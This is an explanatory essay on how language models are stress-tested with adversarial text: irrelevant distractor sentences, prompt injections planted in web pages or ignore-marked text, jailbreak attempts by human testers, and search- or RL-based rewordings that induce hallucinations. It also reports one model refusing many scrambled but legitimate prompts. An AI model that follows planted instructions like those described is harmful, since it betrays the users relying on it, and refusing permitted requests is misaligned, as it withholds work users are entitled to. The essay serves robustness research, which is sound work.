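Accuracy tends to fall less when a program can verify that the extra text is irrelevant. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open-weight models on short chains of deduction surrounded by irrelevant rules. Most models coped with 32 extra rules, and several still answered everything correctly with 128, including two with fewer than 30 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 90% accuracy at 32 rules. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a distilled reasoning model, fell to 65% at 64, so here too training in reasoning did not guarantee robustness.

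In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ensured validity differently. They scrambled competition problems with 13 fixed rules and told the model how to undo each one. For example, one rule alternates the words of two problems, and the model has to solve only the first. A program confirmed that it could recover the original text exactly, so nobody had to read the scrambled text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were largely unaffected, while Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. The open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

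Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last. For all the open-weight models, accuracy on the last problem fell as the number of earlier problems grew. The researchers attribute this to the model's earlier reasoning, which draws attention away from the current problem. This might help explain how a short trigger can do harm. If the trigger makes a model write a much longer chain of steps, those steps could distract it.

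### The attacker's tries and the model's thinking time

CatAttack's 35% success rate was obtained with a limit of 20 rounds, but the released code defaults to ten. If each round had the same independent 2.2% chance of success, ten rounds would yield about 20%, with no change in the attacker or the model under test. The number of tries also affects measured success in stronger attacks. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), one trained attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra 18.3% of the time with one try and 45.0% with ten. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many tries the attacker had.

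With reasoning models, the attacked model's effort matters as well as the attacker's, because the same model can think briefly or at length. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied both the attacker's effort and the model's thinking time. They attacked two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks.

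The main test used addition, multiplication and problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Each prompt included an instruction to ignore the text between two markers. The attacker could write anything there except the closing marker. In each attack, the goal was to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer.

This design avoids two of CatAttack's difficulties. Because the model is told to ignore the marked text, the recorded answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. And a model will rarely answer 42 or seven times the right number by accident, so chance errors hardly affect the success rate, however many tries the attacker gets. The goal of adding 1 is more vulnerable to chance errors, since a slip in arithmetic can produce the same result.

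One attack filled the marked text with a long list of sample problems, all answered the way the attacker wanted. The researchers measured the attack's strength by the number of tokens in the list. Longer lists succeeded more often, but for any given length, the success rate approached zero as the model's thinking time increased.

In another attack similar to CatAttack's loop, a smaller reasoning model proposed a text, received a description of the reply, and tried again, up to 25 times. Unlike CatAttack, it queried the target directly rather than a proxy. The researchers measured how its success varied with the number of tries and the thinking time. On the mathematics tasks, more thinking again reduced the attacker's success.

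Results were similar in a question-answering test built from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model received a question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". Adding more of these instructions made the attack stronger, but its success rate fell to zero in most settings when the model had enough thinking time.

However, more thinking did not always help. When the attacker wanted the model to answer with seven times the correct value, the attack failed if the model did very little thinking, succeeded more often as thinking increased, and became less successful only with still more thinking. The researchers attribute this to the model needing some computation to follow the attacker's pattern at all. A test at only two low levels of thinking could therefore wrongly suggest that the attack keeps getting more successful as thinking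 increases.

White-box attacks were also harder to resist. The researchers used gradient descent to optimise lists of numbers that replaced word representations in the model's input. These lists did not have to correspond to real words, so the attack avoided the main obstacle to gradient attacks on text. Extra thinking helped in nearly all of these tasks, but with enough unrestricted lists the attack succeeded almost every time. When the researchers limited the size of the numbers, the attack was still quite effective at every level of thinking they tested, given enough lists.

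An attack can also aim to shorten a model's thinking. The researchers tried this by combining a prompt that human testers had found and 64 sample problems with wrong answers. The prompt worked considerably better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A model's operator can watch for such an attack, because an unusually short chain of thought is easy to detect. CatAttack's triggers lengthen the chain of thought, so a monitor that looks for short ones would miss them.

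The clearest exception was the test with requests for harmful information, where the looping attacker usually succeeded within a few tries, however much the model thought. The attacker tended to remove the harmful intent from the request, for example by asking for a general comparison of privacy tools. The model's reply broke none of its own rules, but the grading program counted it as a success for the attacker. Zaremba and colleagues concluded that this was largely a disagreement about what counts as a violation, which more thinking cannot resolve.

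The results were more mixed on a related task, in which forty human testers tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five thinking levels. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per forbidden answer at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused the successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest, with nearly identical rates at the top three levels.

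Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with Akimitsu's finding that reasoning gives no protection against red herrings. Zaremba and colleagues varied thinking time within one model, while Akimitsu compared models that also differ in size and training. In the OpenAI arithmetic test, the prompt specifies which text to ignore, and the model only has to follow that rule. With a red herring, the model has to identify a plausible passage as irrelevant without being told. If it gets this wrong at the start, more thinking may only prolong a calculation that uses the wrong inputs.

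## Rewording questions and passages without changing their meaning

CatAttack adds an irrelevant sentence to a question without changing the original words. An attacker can instead reword the question. This tests for oversensitivity, since the answer shouldn't change when the meaning stays the same. Validity is harder to ensure with rewording than with an irrelevant sentence, because rewording changes the words that determine the question's meaning.

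Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, reworded questions about a supplied passage to find versions that cause intrinsic hallucinations, which are answers that contradict the passage or add something it doesn't support. In practice, a system often finds the passage by searching a collection of documents. Sharma and colleagues kept the passage fixed and changed only the question, so that a failure could only come from the model that writes the answer, not the search.

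### How the search finds a rewording

They adapted one of their main attacks from *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a method for multiple-choice questions. In each round, a cheap language model writes several rewordings of every question on a shortlist. The program runs the target model on each rewording and records the probability it assigns to a chosen wrong option, such as "B". It drops rewordings that don't raise this probability above that of the best one so far. A more expensive model then compares the rest with the original question and rejects any that have changed its meaning. The remaining rewordings with the highest probabilities form the next shortlist.

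Open-ended answers have no option letter, so Sharma and colleagues scored rewordings differently. When they could see the target model's probabilities, the program searched for rewordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely. With black-box access, a judge model graded each answer on five criteria, such as whether the passage supports every claim, and the program kept the rewordings whose answers failed the most criteria.

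They also adapted four other attacks. GCG swaps single words using gradients, AutoDAN substitutes synonyms, and PAIR, which CatAttack also builds on, uses an attacker model to rewrite the question. SRA isn't really a rewording, since it leaves the question intact and appends up to three tokens.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on FaithEval, a set of questions with deliberately false passages. The success rate is the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful after a change that a judge model accepted as equivalent. The paper gives no query counts, so the maximum comes from the published settings and assumes one query per candidate.

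| Attack | Maximum queries per question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 80 | 10.7% |
| GCG | 6,400 | 24.0% |
| PAIR | 50 | 32.1% |
| SECA, using probabilities | 300 | 60.7% |
| SRA | not stated | 64.3% |

By the same calculation, the black-box version of SECA needs at most 450 queries per question (5 × 3 candidates over 30 rounds), plus the judging. All of these attacks are scalable because nobody has to write or repair the rewordings by hand.

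### Error rates before and after

The next table shows the share of unfaithful answers from five models, accessed through an online interface, before and after the black-box SECA attack. FailSafeQA contains questions about long company filings, and ANAH-v2 covers general topics.

| Model | FaithEval | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 14% → 52% | 0% → 16% | 0% → 14% |
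| GPT-5-nano | 16% → 58% | 2% → 28% | 0% → 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28% → 78% | 6% → 28% | 0% → 24% |
| GPT-5-chat | 8% → 62% | 4% → 18% | 0% → 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 18% → 64% | 2% → 54% | 0% → 40% |

The test was small. The paper gives 100 examples per set, but the test seems to have used about 50 for these models, because their accuracy figures are all multiples of 2% and the success rates are consistent with that total. On FaithEval, the attack seems to have changed 26 of GPT-5-mini's 37 faithful answers, or 70%, with a Wilson interval from 54% to 83%.

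FaithEval also uses deliberately false passages and counts a model as hallucinating if it ignores the passage and gives the true answer. This is a fair test of whether a model sticks to its source, but it exaggerates how often a rewording would make a model state a falsehood.

In one of the clearer examples, the passage describes the Speicher Allgemeine, a warehouse in Duisburg, as a former granary and adds that its construction in 1936 "transformed the technology of concrete silo construction". Asked about the building's original purpose, the small model Gemma3-1B correctly answered that it was a granary. The search then reworded the question as "What was the initial intent behind the creation of the Speicher Allgemeine?", and the model answered that it was to transform silo construction. A reader would still answer that the building was meant to store grain. The model gave an effect of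 the building instead of its purpose, perhaps because "creation" is closer to the sentence about construction.

Many of the other failures are refusals. In four of the nine printed examples, the model's new answer is "Unable to answer based on given passages." Refusing to answer a question that the passage answers is an error, but a different one from making something up. Another language model sorted the failures into five overlapping categories. For the black-box SECA attack, it labelled 23% of the failures as refusals or hedging, 29% as faulty reasoning and 11% as unsupported content. The five shares add up to 81%, so at least 19% of the failures fitted no category. Some of these may have been acceptable answers that the first judge misgraded.

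### What an equivalence test lets through

A similarity score like TextFooler's takes the least computation of any automatic test for whether a rewording keeps the original meaning, but Liang and colleagues show why it is inadequate. If a question asks for p in the equation 24 = 2p, replacing the 2 with a 3 produces a very similar question, but the answer changes from 12 to 8.

Sharma and colleagues used a similarity score only to narrow the search for GCG and AutoDAN, and found that the score works poorly alone. With a similarity threshold of 0.75, GCG appeared to succeed on every FaithEval question they tried with Gemma3-1B, but the final equivalence test rejected 93% of these successes. Even at a threshold of 0.99, where 1 is the maximum, the test rejected three-quarters of the apparent successes on Gemma3-1B and four-fifths on Llama-3.2-1B.

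The final test applies to every attack and requires entailment in both directions:

$$\mathrm{Eq}(q,q') = \mathrm{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \mathrm{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite makes this decision. Its instructions also require both questions to have the same correct answer, but allow new information that is "important to the question and non-contradictory". PAIR instructs its attacker model to try ambiguity and subtle hints.

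Several of the printed successes would probably not pass a careful reader:

- GCG changed "the total number of shares of common stock" to "the total number per share of common stock". The new question makes no sense, and the model's refusal to answer it is reasonable.
- A question about the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils became one about the biological classification of "an organism that spreads through physical contact". The model answered "transmissible cancer", which fits the passage's account of living cancer cells passing between animals.
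- One request asked for "all the subsidiaries" mentioned in the latest filing of Citizens & Northern Corporation. The rewording dropped "all" and "mentioned" and asked only what the corporation's subsidiary companies are, according to that filing. GPT-5-nano then named three companies instead of five. According to the passage, those three belong directly to the corporation, while its bank set up the other two, so the shorter list is a defensible answer to the new question.

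The last example also points to a flaw in the test. The judge sees the two questions but not the passage, which can determine whether a difference in wording matters. If the corporation's bank had no subsidiaries of its own, the two questions about the filing would have the same answer.

Two human annotators checked the judge by applying its criteria to 150 random examples from different models, attacks and datasets. They agreed with 81.5% and 89.3% of its decisions that a rewording was equivalent, and with 75.0% and 86.8% of its decisions that an answer was a hallucination. An attack succeeds only if both decisions are right. If the errors are independent, the annotators would confirm only 61% to 78% of the apparent successes, and GPT-5-mini's 70% on FaithEval would fall to between 43% and 54%. This estimate is rough because the judge's accuracy may vary between models and datasets, but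 the effect would still be large.

Automatic tests are much more reliable on ordinary rewordings than on those found by search. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people agreed with an automatic pipeline on 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs of ordinary rewordings. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge model found a changed meaning in only 5 of 2,400 ordinary changes, and people agreed with it 94% of the time on a smaller sample. By contrast, the checker in SECA agreed with two annotators on 87% and 81% of pairs. Its scores are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs, of which it accepted 31 and the annotators accepted only 24 and 21.

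These studies used different judges and questions, so the comparison is loose. But the gap is what one would expect if searching for rewordings that cause errors tends to find those whose meaning has changed. Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of zero for their finished attacks, but this was almost inevitable because they measured it with the same checker that had filtered the rewordings.

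### Ordinary changes of wording

Users word the same question differently, but most don't search for the wording that works worst. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested the effect of this ordinary variation. GPT-4.1-mini reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical datasets, sometimes changing the tone. A program removed rewordings that shared at least 80% of their words with the original, and two automatic tests removed those with a different meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 question pairs and agreed with these tests 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset.

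Across 13 models, rewording usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 percentage points and never by more than 7.3. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7% on the math dataset GSM8K and from 38.3% to 37.4% on the factual dataset SimpleQA.

Individual answers varied more than these averages did. GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent results across the wordings of 15% of the GSM8K problems. On the factual set TruthfulQA, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% right both with the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings, but its result changed on 23% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. Some of these changes involved a third category that the factual sets had for questions the model declined to answer.

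As a remedy, Faghih and colleagues had models write several rewordings of each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, for example from 39.4% to 41.8% for GPT-4.1. But some models mainly guessed more often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% to 12.3% correct, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

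Ordinary variation in wording lowers scores more when the system also has to find the passage. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) made questions less formal, less readable or more polite, added typing errors, and translated them into Afrikaans and back. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, these changes lowered scores by an average of 22.5% of their original value for systems that retrieve documents and 10.8% for language models alone. With one retrieval program, informal wording cut the share of useful documents by 40% on a set of real search queries.

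Some of these rewrites are less faithful than others. Translation turned "Which company is HMS Blankney produced by?" into "What company is producing HMS Blankey?", which misspells the ship's name. Cao and colleagues kept rewrites with a similarity score above 0.7, checked 250 by hand, and found that about 95% preserved the answer. Sharma and colleagues kept the passage fixed, which excluded this source of error, so their figures could understate the effect of rewording on a complete system.

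### The worst wording and the average wording

Let $e(q')$ be 1 if a model answers the wording $q'$ incorrectly and 0 otherwise. Let $A(q)$ be the set of all wordings equivalent to a question $q$, and $D$ the frequencies with which people use them. The average-case and worst-case errors on that question are

$$E_{\text{avg}}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q'\sim D}\,[e(q')], \qquad E_{\text{worst}}(q)=\max_{q'\in A(q)} e(q')$$

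Suppose a model fails on one in every hundred wordings of each question, and all wordings are equally common. Its average-case error is 1% and its worst-case error is 100%. Average-case error predicts how often ordinary users will get a wrong answer. Worst-case error matters if someone is looking for a wording that fails, or if an operator wants to promise that phrasing makes no difference. Neither measure can replace the other, so GPT-5-mini's 78% error rate on FaithEval doesn't show how often it misreads a passage in normal use.

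Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, used a small model to generate difficult rewordings of questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when each was reworded once. With five rewordings per question, it failed on at least one rewording for 26.0% of them. If failures were independent, the second figure would be $1-(1-0.099)^5$, or about 41%. The lower actual figure suggests that failures cluster on certain questions.

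The 9.9% leaves out the questions that GPT-5 originally got wrong, so it is also not a drop in accuracy. Rewording may help with some of those questions, as it did in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning can greatly change a model's score. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and about 55% on the best. The worst wording was hard to identify in advance, so a tester generally has to try many.

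A limited search can miss the worst wording, so the error rates that Sharma and colleagues report are a minimum for the worst case, and only to the extent that the rewordings are valid. They describe their result as a lower bound on a model's faithfulness, but a longer search could find more failures and lower that figure.

### Attackers that learn from the target

SECA starts a new search for every question. Yu and colleagues instead trained a rewording model once, using reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and about 7,000 questions it could answer. In the first stage, a rewording earned points for keeping the meaning and for differing from other rewordings of the same question. In the second, it earned points only if it also made Qwen2.5-3B answer wrongly. A rewording that changed the meaning always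 scored zero.

Training took about 28 hours on eight GPUs. The finished model writes rewordings without querying the model under test, and these rewordings transfer to GPT-5, a far stronger model.

The training mainly helps a small model catch up with a large one. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, received the same instruction to write confusing but equivalent questions, without any training for the task. With one rewording per question, it made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions that Qwen had originally answered correctly, compared with 45.5% for the trained model. With five, the two were about equal.

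The same judge decided whether a rewording had changed the meaning in both training and testing, so the rewording model could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a human check on 100 TruthfulQA questions, annotators accepted 83% of the single rewordings, only slightly below the judge's 87% over the whole set.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained an attacker to replace individual words and tested it on classifiers for natural language inference. During training, the attacker replaces words at random positions and earns a reward equal to the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. It can then attack new sentences without further training. It finds the three most influential words, as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 replacements for each until the predicted label changes.

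The attack cut the accuracy of BERT classifiers to 2.0% on one dataset and to 0.9% and 0.8% on two versions of another, with an average of 13 to 16 queries per example, not counting those used in training. The same attacker without training already lowered accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%, so most of the effect came from the basic design. Chen and colleagues also ran a test they call "generative Q&A", but it measures whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not whether they answer correctly.

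The low accuracy figures also depend on labels that nobody checked. The reward can include a similarity score, weighted by $1-\alpha$:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{sem}}$$

Here $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the fall in confidence and $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity to the original text. In the final setting $\alpha$ is 1, so the attacker receives no reward for preserving meaning. Some changes, such as replacing the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", are harmless. Others, such as replacing "kid" with "girl", may change whether one sentence follows from the other, but the test would still count the classifier's new answer as an error.
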